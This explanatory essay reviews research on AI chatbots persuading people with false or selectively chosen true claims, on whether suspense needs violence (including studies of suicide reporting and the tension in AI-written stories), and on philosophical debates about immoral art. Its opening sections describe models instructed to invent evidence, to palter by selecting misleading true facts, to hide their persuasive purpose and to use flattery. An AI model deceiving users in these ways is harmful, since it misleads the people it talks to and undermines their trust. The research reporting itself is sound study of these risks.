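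This third experiment comes closest to a removal experiment on falsehood, but Costello and colleagues added it late, did not preregister it separately, and recruited its participants separately. The participants' average age was 48, compared with 59 in the first two experiments. A difference between the samples can't easily explain why promotion became so much weaker while debunking hardly changed. But the instruction may have done more than remove falsehoods, for example by making the model's tone more cautious.

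Promotion probably became weaker because the replacement claims were worse, as the number of substantive claims per conversation barely changed, from 12.6 to 12.0. On a policy question, a model can replace an invented statistic with a real one that supports the same point. No real document shows that the government staged the moon landings, so an honest promoter has to use evidence that only hints at it. This would reconcile the results with the finding that false claims persuade no better than true ones. Falsehoods then help to persuade people of some conclusions and are an avoidable by-product for others, depending largely on whether the conclusion is true.

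### How true statements mislead

Promoting conspiracy theories still worked to some extent without many false claims. For example, a model might tell someone that the United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the moon, and that NASA concluded it had probably erased and reused the original tapes of the first moonwalk. Both statements are true, but the model doesn't mention that television networks kept recordings of the broadcast, or that the Apollo missions brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil. Costello and colleagues use the term "paltering" for creating a false impression with true statements.

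Fact-checking can't catch a misleading selection of true facts. Suppose there are 100 relevant facts about an event, and 10 of them look suspicious. A fair sample of 10 would include about one of those. A promoter can choose all 10 suspicious ones, and a listener who takes them for a fair sample will conclude that something is badly wrong. A fact-checker would rate both sets fully accurate. David Rand, who worked on several of these studies, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims by political chatbots "can still mislead by omission".

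Costello and colleagues also looked at the quarter of conversations promoting a theory that had the most accurate claims. In the first two experiments, these raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, nearly as much as the average promoting conversation. People may have picked theories with better evidence there, so the comparison doesn't prove that lies added nothing. But a developer who penalized only false claims would leave much of this persuasion in place.

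To detect paltering, a checker has to judge the whole argument by asking what it left out or whether a typical listener ended up closer to the truth. The second question requires the developer to know the right answer, which is a reasonable assumption for the moon landings but much less reasonable for a disputed tax policy.

The fourth experiment tested four of the most capable models at the time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2. All were allowed to invent evidence. Claude raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok by 20.9 and Gemini by 16.1. GPT-5.2 argued against the theories in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to argue for them, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average.

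Claude was the most persuasive of the three models that complied, although it lied the least. False claims made up 40.7% of its supporting claims, compared with 82.1% of Grok's and 88.6% of Gemini's. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, especially since they also differ in skill. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Claude models were also the most persuasive on politics and Grok the least. Still, the idea that models persuade better when they lie more would not easily explain the ranking of these three.

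GPT-5.2 also shows that a developer can build a model that largely refuses to argue for falsehoods. It mostly changed which side it argued for, whereas an instruction not to invent evidence changes how a model argues. Switching sides also addresses paltering, provided the model is right about which theories are false.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

Aristotle's prediction is easiest to test on questions with known answers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that paid people for correct answers to ten two-option quiz questions. While they answered, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person tried to steer them, sometimes towards the right answer and sometimes towards the wrong one. The human persuaders earned money for succeeding.

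| Persuader | Correct when steered to the right answer | Correct when steered to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive than people were, both when telling the truth and when lying. Quiz takers chose the answer it recommended 88.6% of the time when it was telling the truth and 45.7% of the time when it was lying. That comparison favors the truth because most people would have chosen the right answer with no help. Claude's honest advice raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with people who took the quiz alone, and its lies lowered accuracy by 15.1, so lying had the slightly larger effect.

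That comparison is also flawed, because people who take the quiz alone get 29.8% of the questions wrong, so good advice can raise accuracy by at most 29.8 points, while bad advice can lower it by up to 70.2. Claude's honest advice produced 41% of the possible improvement, and its lies produced 22% of the possible damage. By this measure, the truth is nearly twice as persuasive. All three calculations use the same data, so a claim that truth does or doesn't have an advantage means little without the comparison it is based on.

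A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, found a similar pattern. Honest advice raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6%, and deceptive advice lowered it to 57.8%.

Quiz takers' compliance with Claude's lies fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while their compliance with its honest advice showed no clear decline. People who stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's efforts were less willing to follow any of its advice afterwards. Lying can therefore make a persuader less effective with the same audience later, if the audience notices.

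Persuading people often doesn't require telling them falsehoods. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*) had people discuss five reasoning questions with a model that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right model 38%. Arguing for the truth helped only when participants were already confident in their own answers. Of the tactics that Jones and colleagues examined, flattery had the strongest association with success.

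The conspiracy experiments support Aristotle somewhat more. In the first one, debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. After the model had promoted a theory, a second conversation rebutting its false claims brought belief below where it had started. This test was unusually favorable to correction, because the rebuttal came at once and participants had just learned that the first model might have lied to them. Voters who hear a false claim from a chatbot rarely get such a prompt correction or warning.

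The clearest difference was in what people were willing to repeat. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 points and increased the proportion who would publish one opposing it by 22.2 points. Promotion by Claude or Grok increased the proportion who would publish a supportive post by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance, even though both models had greatly changed people's private beliefs. Perhaps people worry more about being wrong in public. If so, a false belief that a chatbot creates may spread less than a true one, though nobody in the experiment posted anything.

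### Persuasion that depends on a hidden purpose

A persuader can say only true things, select them fairly and still conceal that it is trying to persuade. The information prompt includes this concealment, since it instructs the model not to reveal its goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested what happens when people are shown the chatbot's aim. Some participants saw only a prominent label saying that the chatbot was an AI. Others saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. The chatbot had no information about which version people had seen.

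The AI label alone made no difference, probably because 98% of people without a label also realized that they were talking to an AI. When the chatbot's instructions were revealed, people's opinions still shifted by 6.3 points, half the 12.6-point shift without that disclosure. People also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. On these issues, revealing the instructions reduced persuasion by a larger share than removing most of the false claims did when GPT-4o kept promoting conspiracy theories.

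An honest campaign might lose less than half. People learned from the disclosure both that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and that somebody had instructed it to hide this, and the second fact alone could make them suspicious. To separate the effects of these two facts, researchers would need to test a chatbot that had no instructions to hide anything and announced its aim at the start. The disclosure also made people less approving of the campaign's methods and more willing to see it punished, so a campaign that hides its purpose risks a backlash as well as a loss of persuasion if somebody reveals it later.

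## Do vivid and suspenseful stories need violence or dangerous detail?

Thriller writers also hide things from their audience, but readers expect and enjoy this. The usual complaint about thrillers is that they are violent. Critics worry that violent stories and games make people aggressive or callous, and researchers still disagree about whether they do. A producer who cuts the violence as a precaution will want to know how much suspense the story loses.

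### Where suspense comes from

Dolf Zillmann, who studied the psychology of entertainment, thought that suspense is mostly fear on somebody else's behalf. Viewers come to like a character, see that something bad may happen to her, and dread it. The more likely the harm looks, the greater the suspense, until the harm is certain and the suspense ends. (Viewers can also fear for a wicked character, and some critics count that sympathy as an artistic merit.)

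This account requires a threat, but the threat can be nonviolent, such as a mother losing custody of her child. Even a violent threat doesn't have to be carried out to create suspense. Alfred Hitchcock liked to describe a bomb under a table. If it goes off without warning, the audience gets fifteen seconds of surprise, but if they have seen someone plant it, they get fifteen minutes of suspense before the explosion.

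Three economists proposed a definition that mentions neither characters nor harm. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, call a moment more suspenseful when the audience's next belief has a greater variance. In other words, viewers expect to learn something soon that could change their minds a lot. For a question with two possible answers, the formula is

suspense = Σ (probability of each piece of news) × (belief after that news − belief now)²

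Suppose a jury is about to announce its verdict and a viewer thinks the probability of a guilty verdict is 0.5. The announcement will move her belief to either 1 or 0, so the variance of her next belief is 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.25. If she is already 90% sure of a guilty verdict, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If the judge postpones the announcement until tomorrow, the suspense drops to zero for now, although the viewer is as uncertain as before.

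If readers update their beliefs correctly, these variances add up to the same average total over a story, however the author arranges the clues. A murder mystery that starts at even odds and ends in certainty has a total of 0.25, but the author can choose how to spread it. If the suspense readers feel is the square root of the variance, a single scene that reveals everything produces 0.5, while four chapters with a variance of 0.0625 each produce 0.25 apiece, or 1 altogether.

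Suppose the first of these four chapters makes the accused look guilty. The table shows what the other three must be like if no reversal has happened yet.

| Chapter | Belief in guilt at the start | Chance of a reversal | Belief in guilt after a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 85% | 9% | 7% |
| 4 | 93% | 7% | 0% |

The reversals become rarer and larger. Ely and colleagues recognize this as the usual plot of a mystery novel, in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *An economic model of the mystery novel, and are sports suspense-optimal?* (2015).

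Zillmann would expect more suspense when a hero has a 10% chance of survival than when the odds are even, while the economists' formula predicts less. In 1982 Paul Comisky and Jennings Bryant varied a hero's apparent chance of survival, and viewers felt the most suspense when he seemed almost certain to fail, as Zillmann predicted. But *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reports an experiment with a card game based on blackjack, in which the formula helped to explain when players felt suspense. The game has no hero who might be hurt, so uncertainty can evidently produce some suspense without a threat of injury, though dread may add to it.

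The formula also leaves out how much the audience cares. Danger to life is an easy way to make people care, but a penalty shoot-out can do it too. Gore has no direct role in either account, because viewers already know what happened when they see the wound. It might still help early in a story by showing what the killer can do.

Uncertainty can also be harmful without violence. Ely and colleagues apply their theory to casinos, and it also fits loot boxes, which are packages of random items that players buy in video games. A box with a 1% chance of an item worth $100 to the player is worth $1 on average, but the standard deviation of its value is about $10. The suspense of opening one box encourages the player to buy another, and some players spend more than they can afford. Studies have repeatedly found that people with gambling problems spend more on loot boxes, though it is less clear which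 causes which. Selling the items at fixed prices would remove both the harm and the suspense, while a spending limit would cap the losses and leave the first few boxes just as exciting.

### Editing the violence out of television

Producers argue that people love violence and that television gives them what they want, according to Indiana Daily Student's *Television audiences might enjoy action over violence* (2010). Weaver and Wilson (2009), in *The Role of Graphic and Sanitized Violence in the Enjoyment of Television Dramas*, tested this by editing episodes of five violent series, including *The Sopranos* and *24*, into three versions each: one with graphic violence, one with violence but no gore, and one with no violence. More than 400 people each watched one of the fifteen versions, chosen at random. After Weaver and Wilson adjusted for how much action viewers perceived, people enjoyed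 the nonviolent versions significantly more than either of the violent ones. This was true of both men and women, including aggressive viewers and thrill-seekers.

The adjustment matters because cutting a fight also cuts some action. The result suggests that viewers would enjoy a chase more than an equally lively fight. But an editor who cuts the fight without replacing it may still end up with a duller episode. Viewers' ratings of the action may also partly reflect how much they liked the show, which would distort the adjusted comparison.

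Weaver and other colleagues later varied action and violence separately in a cartoon shown to 128 children aged 5 to 11. The violence did not make the children like the cartoon more. *Reconceptualizing Attraction to Media Violence*, a dissertation that used the same five-episode design, also combined earlier studies. Across those studies, violence reduced enjoyment and had no effect on which programs people chose to watch.

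A later experiment reached a different result about what people choose to watch. Andrew Weaver and Matthew Kobach gave 191 students descriptions of episodes from four violent dramas, then showed them either the original episodes or edited ones. Descriptions of violence attracted the students, but they enjoyed the episodes more without it, according to Pacific Standard's *Television Violence Enticing, But Not Satisfying*. This may be because sensational material can capture attention automatically, whether or not people go on to enjoy it, as Stanca, Gui and Gallucci suggest. If so, a broadcaster who removes violence could lose viewers while pleasing the ones who stay, and audience figures would be a poor measure of enjoyment.

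### Violence in video games

Players take part in a game's violence, so they might miss it more than television viewers do. Przybylski, Ryan and Rigby (2009) studied this with surveys and experiments in *The motivating role of violence in video games*. According to Live Science's *Video Game Violence Not Why Most Play*, the two surveys covered 2,670 frequent players, who rated their favorite games. People enjoyed a game more if it made them feel free to choose what to do and good at doing it. After the researchers accounted for those feelings, a game's level of violence added little to their predictions of enjoyment.

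In one of the four experiments, the researchers turned the shooting game *Half-Life 2* into either a bloody battle or a kind of tag in which opponents floated away unharmed. In another, they varied the gore in *House of the Dead III*, a zombie-shooting game, from no blood to realistic wounds. Medical Xpress (2009) reports that, across the studies, extra violence added little to players' enjoyment and sometimes reduced it. Players with aggressive personalities were more likely to prefer violent games but did not reliably enjoy them more.

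The tag game is the better test, because a player who shoots bloodless zombies is still shooting. One of the researchers, Scott Rigby, worked for a company that had developed the questionnaire about players' needs, so he had some interest in finding that those needs mattered. Still, the experiments and the television studies both suggest that people enjoy the action, competition and high stakes that often come with violence more than they enjoy the injuries. A writer can supply all three without violence.

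This may not hold for every kind of story. A slasher film has less plot than *The Sopranos* to keep viewers interested if the violence is removed, and a war film without violence would misrepresent its subject. Waddell, Bailey and colleagues note in *When Media Violence Awakens our Better Nature* that stories about the real consequences of violence often win critical praise. The violence in these stories is meant to be unpleasant, so an experiment that measures only enjoyment could miss what it adds.

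### What vividness does to attention, memory and belief

A vivid account is concrete, emotionally interesting and easy to picture. People tend to notice such accounts, and they remember concrete words better than abstract ones. They also judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, so a memorable plane crash can make flying seem more dangerous than driving.

The evidence that vivid messages are more persuasive is weak. *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, a 1982 review by Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson, covered experiments that mostly compared a vivid and a dull version of the same message. The vivid version usually persuaded people no better. Taylor and Thompson thought the laboratory setting might partly explain this. Participants read whatever the experimenter gives them, so a vivid message can't benefit from attracting more attention.

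In a 1993 study, Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly found that vivid messages were less persuasive than plain ones when people were free to let their attention wander, apparently because the colorful details distracted them from the argument. However, a 2016 meta-analysis (a study that statistically combines earlier results) by Jérôme Blondé and Fabien Girandola found a small average advantage for vividness. Vivid details probably make a message more persuasive if they illustrate its main point and less persuasive otherwise.

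Vivid cases have a clearer effect on how serious people think a problem is. In 1994 Rhonda Gibson and Zillmann had people read a news report on carjacking that described either typical cases or extreme ones, in which the victims died. Readers of the extreme cases considered carjacking a more serious national problem. The harm here came from the choice of cases. A journalist could describe a typical carjacking just as vividly, though the story would probably be less gripping.

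### Reports of suicide

Vivid detail may do the most damage in news about suicide. Researchers call a rise in suicides after such news the Werther effect. The name comes from the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel, whose suicide young men across Europe reportedly imitated. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, a suicide researcher in Vienna, and his collaborators have produced much of the evidence.

In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020) combined the 20 best studies they could find. Suicides rose by 13% (plausible range 8% to 18%) after reports that a celebrity had died by suicide, typically over the following four weeks. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. This larger rise suggests imitation, because grief or a bad month for the economy could raise suicides in general but would not easily explain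 why one method became more common. General coverage of suicide had no detectable effect. The researchers found signs that journals had published some positive results more readily than negative ones, which would exaggerate the effect.

Suicides don't visibly rise after every celebrity death. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* reports no apparent increase in those countries after the actor Robin Williams died in 2014, although three studies elsewhere did find one.

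The 30% figure also doesn't compare reports that described the method with reports that left it out. *Is the narrative the message?* (Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2022) came closer to that comparison, using 6,367 articles available to readers in Toronto between 2011 and 2014. Suicides tended to rise in the weeks after the 2,882 articles that either covered a celebrity's suicide or described the method in someone else's. They fell after 355 articles about coping and getting help, and changed little after the rest. But many of these articles came out in the same weeks, so the same deaths were counted for more than one article. The analysis treats the articles as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

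An earlier Austrian study, *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues, 2010), introduced the idea that some stories prevent suicide. The researchers compared suicides in the week after each of 497 newspaper articles with those in an earlier week. Suicides fell after articles about people who had considered suicide but found another way through a crisis. The researchers named this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of killing himself. Suicides rose after repeated coverage of the same death and after articles that spread myths about suicide. Detailed accounts of how someone had died had no significant link with later suicides.

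Oddly, the Austrian study also found that suicides rose after articles that quoted experts or gave a helpline number. Newspapers may have put this material into otherwise sensational articles, or printed helpline numbers when suicides were already increasing. Because these correlations are so hard to interpret, the failure to find a link with detail isn't strong evidence that detail is safe.

Researchers can test hopeful stories in randomized trials, though they can't ethically do the same with reports that might lead to suicides. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined data from six randomized trials, covering 569 vulnerable participants. People who read or watched a personal story of recovery had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts than people who got an unrelated story. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations,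 which would put the average person in the recovery group below about 59% of the comparison group. The stories had no clear effect on willingness to seek help. In a newer experiment, *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025), recovery posts by influencers reduced suicidal thoughts and made people more willing to seek help.

A recovery story can include a named person, a frightening night and an uncertain ending, which can make it as vivid as a story about a death. A journalist can therefore keep much of what holds a reader's attention while changing what the reader might imitate. However, the trials measured suicidal thoughts, and only for up to four weeks, so they can't show how many deaths such stories prevent.

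### Guidance for journalists

The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention publish guidelines that aim to prevent imitation without preventing coverage. The 2023 edition advises journalists not to describe the method or location, sensationalize the death, blame it on a single cause or keep repeating the story. It recommends stories about coping, and accurate information about where to find help. (In the United States and Canada, people can call or text 988. In Britain and Ireland, the Samaritans answer on 116 123.)

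*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries on what happened after guidelines for reporting suicide came out. The share of articles that left out the suicide method rose by a third. Reports also became more likely to include accurate facts about suicide and less likely to reduce a death to one cause. Suicides fell by 3%, but this estimate comes from only three studies, and the true change could be anything from a 16% fall to an 11% rise.

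Some journalists have resisted the guidelines because they consider the evidence too weak to justify changing their reporting. That objection would be stronger if the changes spoiled the reporting. Leaving out the method removes one fact, which usually doesn't explain the person's life or what might have helped. Following the advice not to put the story at the top of the news may lose more readers than omitting the method would. To measure either loss, researchers would need to show people matched versions of a report and ask how interesting and informative they were.

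### The disputed effect of *13 Reasons Why*

Fiction is harder to study because fewer researchers have examined it. The main dispute concerns *13 Reasons Why*, a 2017 Netflix series about a 17-year-old girl who dies by suicide. Suicide prevention groups objected to an explicit scene of her death and to the story around it, which suggested that seeking help was useless and that suicide might benefit other people.

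Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, found two reasonably sound studies of fiction and suicide deaths, one American and one Canadian, both about this series. They combined the two and estimated that suicides among young people were 18% above the expected number after the series was released, with a plausible range of 9% to 27%. Researchers who had led the two studies also worked on the meta-analysis, so it is not an independent check on their findings. An earlier meta-analysis had concluded that fictional suicides have no effect, but it mixed very different kinds of study and left out several important ones.

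Daniel Romer reanalyzed the data from another American study, which had reported a large increase in suicides among boys. After allowing for the rising trend in teenage suicide, he found that the boys' increase had begun in the month before the series came out. He found no clear increase among girls, who might have been expected to identify more with the main character. Monthly national totals don't show who watched the series, so it is hard to tell a real effect from a coincidence.

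Netflix cut the scene in July 2019. The makers had originally defended it as a way to show how horrible suicide is, but they later decided that the series could make its point without it. Because they knew the work well, their judgment is some evidence that the loss was small. But the cut is a poor test of the effect of removing the scene, because much of the audience had already seen the original. It also left the rest of the plot unchanged, including the message about seeking help. If the Toronto researchers are right that the overall story matters as well as the details, the edit removed only part of the danger.

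### Do stories by language models lack tension?

AI developers train language models to avoid some kinds of violent and dangerous content, and readers often find the models' stories flat, but this doesn't show that the training causes the flatness. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the flatness by scoring the stories' tension. After each sentence, starting a tenth of the way through a story, one language model guessed the ending 100 times, and a second model checked the guesses against the real ending. The more guesses were wrong, the higher the story's tension score.

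| Stories | Wrong guesses, average | Wrong guesses, last fifth of story | Quality score from a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 77% | 61% | 78.6 |
| Amateur, curated | 69% | 31% | 60.9 |
| Amateur, uncurated | 66% | 38% | 45.8 |
| Ten leading models | 63% | 22% | 81.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 14% | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a plan | 75% | 34% | 85.0 |

The models' stories were the most predictable, especially near the end, yet the model judge rated them above professional fiction. None of the judge's 22 criteria directly measured tension. A developer who trained a model on those scores would have little reason to expect its stories to become more suspenseful.

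Unpredictability isn't quite the same as suspense, since an incoherent story is also hard to predict. By Ely and colleagues' definition, a story with an unknown ending is suspenseful only if readers expect to learn something soon. The guessing model may also predict stories by other language models more easily, because those models have similar tendencies. Five expert readers' tension ratings for six stories broadly agreed with the measure (a correlation of 0.66), but six stories are too few to rule out chance.

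Sui and colleagues then had the models study a well-regarded story and, before writing their own, plan in detail what each scene should reveal and hold back. For Sonnet 4.6, this closed 43% of the gap with *The New Yorker* in the last fifth of the story, and the judge's score didn't change significantly. Shared habits can't easily explain this improvement, since the same model wrote both sets of stories.

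Sui and colleagues examine several professionally written stories, including John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", in which a married man walks a woman home and looks around her apartment. The tension comes from an attraction that neither of them mentions, rather than from violence. With 91% of the story told, 45 of the 100 guesses about the ending were still wrong.

These experiments did not test whether safety training causes the flatness. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) found that models choose their words more predictably than professional writers do and that alignment, the further training that makes a model behave as its developers want, widens the gap. But alignment rewards clear and complete answers as well as safety, and a model that has learned to answer questions promptly may resolve a story's mystery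 just as quickly.

Researchers also disagree about why models play villains poorly. On the Moral RolePlay benchmark, models played characters less convincingly the more wicked the characters were, and the researchers who built it mainly blamed safety training. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) instead attributes the problem to the text that models learn from, in which stories about people behaving well are more common. That might explain weak villains, but it doesn't explain low tension well, because the training text also contains many suspenseful stories written by people.

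Developers could separate these explanations by training copies of one model that differ only in whether they receive the safety examples, then having readers compare their stories. The planning experiment is already evidence against the strongest version of the complaint, because Sonnet 4.6 kept the ending uncertain for much longer with the plan than without it, even though its safety training was the same.

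## Can a moral flaw be part of what makes a work good?

Many novelists and television writers can make an audience fond of a bad person, and a model that can't write a convincing villain lacks this skill. Some philosophers of art think that creating that fondness can be both a moral flaw in a work and one of its merits. If they are right, the flaw and the merit can be the same thing, which is the strictest kind of coupling because no rewrite could separate them.

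Most philosophers in this dispute look for a work's moral flaw in the attitude it expresses toward its subject, so a story about murder isn't flawed just because murder is wrong. The silent film *The Birth of a Nation* is flawed because it glorifies the Ku Klux Klan. Autonomists hold that such flaws have no bearing on how good a work is as art. *The triumph in triumph of the will* (Dickie, 2005) takes this view of Leni Riefenstahl's Nazi propaganda film, arguing that its moral defects are horrible but not aesthetic. Moralists think that a moral flaw can make a work worse as art but never better, while immoralists think that it sometimes makes the work better. The two camps disagree over the "valence constraint", the rule that moral flaws can only lower a work's aesthetic value and moral merits can only raise it. *Immoralism and the Valence Constraint* (Harold, 2008) defends this rule.

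### Moderate moralism and ethicism

Noël Carroll started the current debate with *Moderate Moralism* (1996). He argues that a story fails as art when it doesn't get the response its author wanted, such as pity or laughter. Oscar Wilde was complaining of such a failure in Dickens's writing when he joked that only the stony-hearted could get through the death of Little Nell without laughing. A moral flaw can cause the same failure. Carroll's example, as Hanson recounts in *Two Dogmas of the Artistic-Ethical Interaction Debate*, is Bret Easton Ellis's novel *American Psycho*. Ellis meant his serial killer as a satire on the 1980s finance industry, but Carroll thinks the murders are so graphic that readers can't enjoy the parody.

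Carroll's moralism is moderate because he says only that moral flaws sometimes spoil a work. As Kieran (2001) notes in *In Defence of the Ethical Evaluation of Narrative Art*, Carroll also counts a flaw against a work if morally sensitive readers would recoil from it, even when its actual readers don't.

Berys Gaut defends a stronger view, ethicism. In *Art, Emotion and Ethics* (2007), he argues that every aesthetically relevant moral flaw makes a work worse to some extent, although its other qualities may more than make up for it. His best-known argument, the merited-response argument, concerns the responses that a work "prescribes", or calls on its audience to have. Stear, in *Fatal Prescription*, analyzes it in detail, and in outline it runs as follows:

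1. A work that prescribes an unethical response expresses an unethical attitude, which is an ethical flaw.
2. An unethical response is never merited.
3. Prescribing an unmerited response is an aesthetic flaw.
4. Therefore, a work that prescribes an unethical response has an aesthetic flaw as well as an ethical one.

For example, by this argument a comedy that invites people to laugh at heartless cruelty does not merit laughter, even if the audience laughs.

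Stear objects that "prescribe" can mean either trying to get a response from the audience or recommending that response toward real people and events. Step 1 needs the second meaning, because the director of a horror comedy can get a laugh from a beheading without suggesting that real beheadings are funny. But Stear thinks only the attempt to get the response matters aesthetically. If Steven Spielberg had made *Jaws* to persuade people to wipe out great white sharks, the shark would be just as frightening. The argument can work if "prescribe" means both things at once, but then the recommendation explains the ethical flaw and the attempt explains the aesthetic flaw, so Gaut has not connected the two.

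Gaut's counterexample is a scene in the dark comedy *Fargo* in which a killer feeds a body into a woodchipper. Gaut doubts that the scene would be funny if the film-makers had committed similar murders themselves. Stear replies that viewers might feel too uncomfortable to laugh, but that the scene would be no worse. Stear's claim is easier to accept about *Jaws* than about *Fargo*, perhaps because laughing at a joke often feels like siding with the joker, while being frightened of a shark doesn't involve siding with anybody.

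### Wrong to laugh at, but still funny

Daniel Jacobson, who first defended a version of immoralism in *In Praise of Immoral Art* (1997), rejects step 2. A response can be wrong to have and still fit its object. Getting angry with your boss may lose you a promotion, which is a good reason to stay calm, but the boss may still have done something outrageous. Similarly, it may be cruel to laugh at a joke even if it is funny. Jacobson would say that the laughter is fitting but morally inappropriate, and that Gaut's use of "merited" confuses fittingness with moral appropriateness.

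Gaut imagines a comedy full of hilarious jokes so vicious that the audience sits in silence, correctly believing that it would be wrong to be amused. He concludes that the comedy is not an aesthetic success. In a review of Gaut's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Jacobson points out that the jokes are still hilarious, since Gaut stipulated that they are. Gaut could exempt vicious humor from his theory, but Jacobson thinks the same problem would arise for pity, admiration and the other feelings that stories call for.

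A joke can therefore be funny even when it is wrong to laugh, but morality might still affect whether some jokes are funny. *Against the Moralistic Fallacy* (Jordan and Patridge, 2012) accepts that a joke can be funny when we have strong moral reasons not to be amused. It adds that a joke is funny only if a suitably sensitive person would see some reason to be amused, and that moral considerations sometimes best explain why such a person sees none.

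Gaut had already tried to explain why cruel jokes can seem funny because of their cruelty. His main example in *Just Joking* (1998) is the British politician Denis Healey's remark that being attacked by his opponent Geoffrey Howe was "like being savaged by a dead sheep". On Gaut's account, the remark is funny because it is so accurate, since Howe's attack was feeble and his hair was woolly. Gaut considers the remark aggressive but not vicious, because Howe was a thick-skinned politician who deserved it. If it had deeply wounded Howe, Gaut thinks the humor would have been flawed.

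Gaut underestimates how easily a joke can be accurate but unjust. Even if Howe had been thin-skinned, he could have made the same feeble attack, and Healey's comparison with a dead sheep would have been just as exact. The joke would have been crueler, but not obviously less witty.

### What an immoral story can teach

Matthew Kieran argues that some works are better for being immoral because their immorality teaches us something. In Graham Greene's short story "The Destructors", a gang of teenagers demolishes an old man's house from the inside, and Greene tells the story so skillfully that readers start to cheer them on. Kieran considers this a moral flaw, but it also lets readers understand how people come to enjoy doing wrong without doing wrong themselves.

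The Japanese paper *不道徳主義再考* (2024) makes the natural objection that the merit is then the insight, and the flaw is only a means to it. The insight may even have moral value, since understanding the appeal of evil can help people resist it.

Gaut also denies that a work can teach anything by taking a false moral view, because nobody can teach a falsehood. Jacobson answers that fiction can show what the world looks like to someone with vicious values, and that readers can learn this whether or not those values are right. This seems correct, but it doesn't show that the story has to be morally flawed. Greene could have lured his readers into cheering for the gang in order to make them ashamed afterwards. That story would offer the same temptation and much the same insight while expressing a decent attitude. Gaut often defends disturbing works by reading them this way, although Jacobson finds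 some of those readings strained.

### The rough hero

A. W. Eaton looked for a case in which a work's moral flaw is itself a merit. In *Robust Immoralism* (2012), she describes missing Tony Soprano, the gangster at the center of the television series *The Sopranos*, as if he were an old friend. Tony is also a murderer, a thief and a bigot. Eaton calls such a character a "rough hero", a phrase from David Hume, who thought readers could not care what happens to such people. The rough hero's vices are serious and central to his personality, and the story does not excuse them.

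Eaton argues that making us like a repellent person is wrong, but also an artistic achievement. We normally resist sympathizing with people we find repellent, so a writer needs great skill to overcome that resistance. Viewers end up in an unusual state of mind, where they both like and condemn Tony Soprano and can't settle the conflict. A gentler Tony would be easier to like, but the series would lose that conflict.

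Other philosophers doubt whether the argument succeeds. Paris (2018), in *The 'Moralism' in Immoralism*, objects that Eaton relies on unstated moralist assumptions. Shpall (2024), in *Immoral Artistry?*, considers hers the best immoralist account so far, but criticizes it through a close reading of *The Sopranos* and another crime series, *The Wire*. It is also debatable whether *The Sopranos* has the flaw. Near the end, Tony's psychiatrist drops him as a patient after reading that therapy helps people like him manipulate others. Viewers whom Tony has charmed for six seasons may take this as a criticism of themselves. If so, the series perhaps resembles the decent version of Greene's story.

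### Better for the feature, or better because it is a flaw?

Suppose that *The Sopranos* is better because it gets viewers to like Tony, and that getting viewers to like Tony is a moral flaw. It does not follow that the series is better because it has a moral flaw. Stear gives the example of someone who sets off a motion sensor by dancing the Macarena. The dance triggers the sensor only because it is movement, and a waltz would trigger it too.

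One way to test whether a moral flaw makes a work better is to imagine that the same feature stays but is no longer a flaw. Suppose the makers of *The Sopranos* had planned from the start to expose our weakness for charming criminals, and made this plain in the last episode. The series would then express a decent attitude. A viewer halfway through would still feel the same conflict, because it comes from Tony's charm and his crimes, which don't depend on the attitude of the series.

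The test gives a similar result for the joke about the drunken Irishman in the bar. Two people tell it with the same words and timing, one with affection for the Irish and the other with contempt. On Gaut's view, only the contemptuous telling is morally flawed, and it is also less funny. An immoralist has to show that the contemptuous telling is funnier because the contempt is wrong. Some listeners would probably laugh more at it, but they may enjoy the humiliation whether or not it is unjust, since people also enjoyed seeing Howe humiliated when he arguably deserved it.

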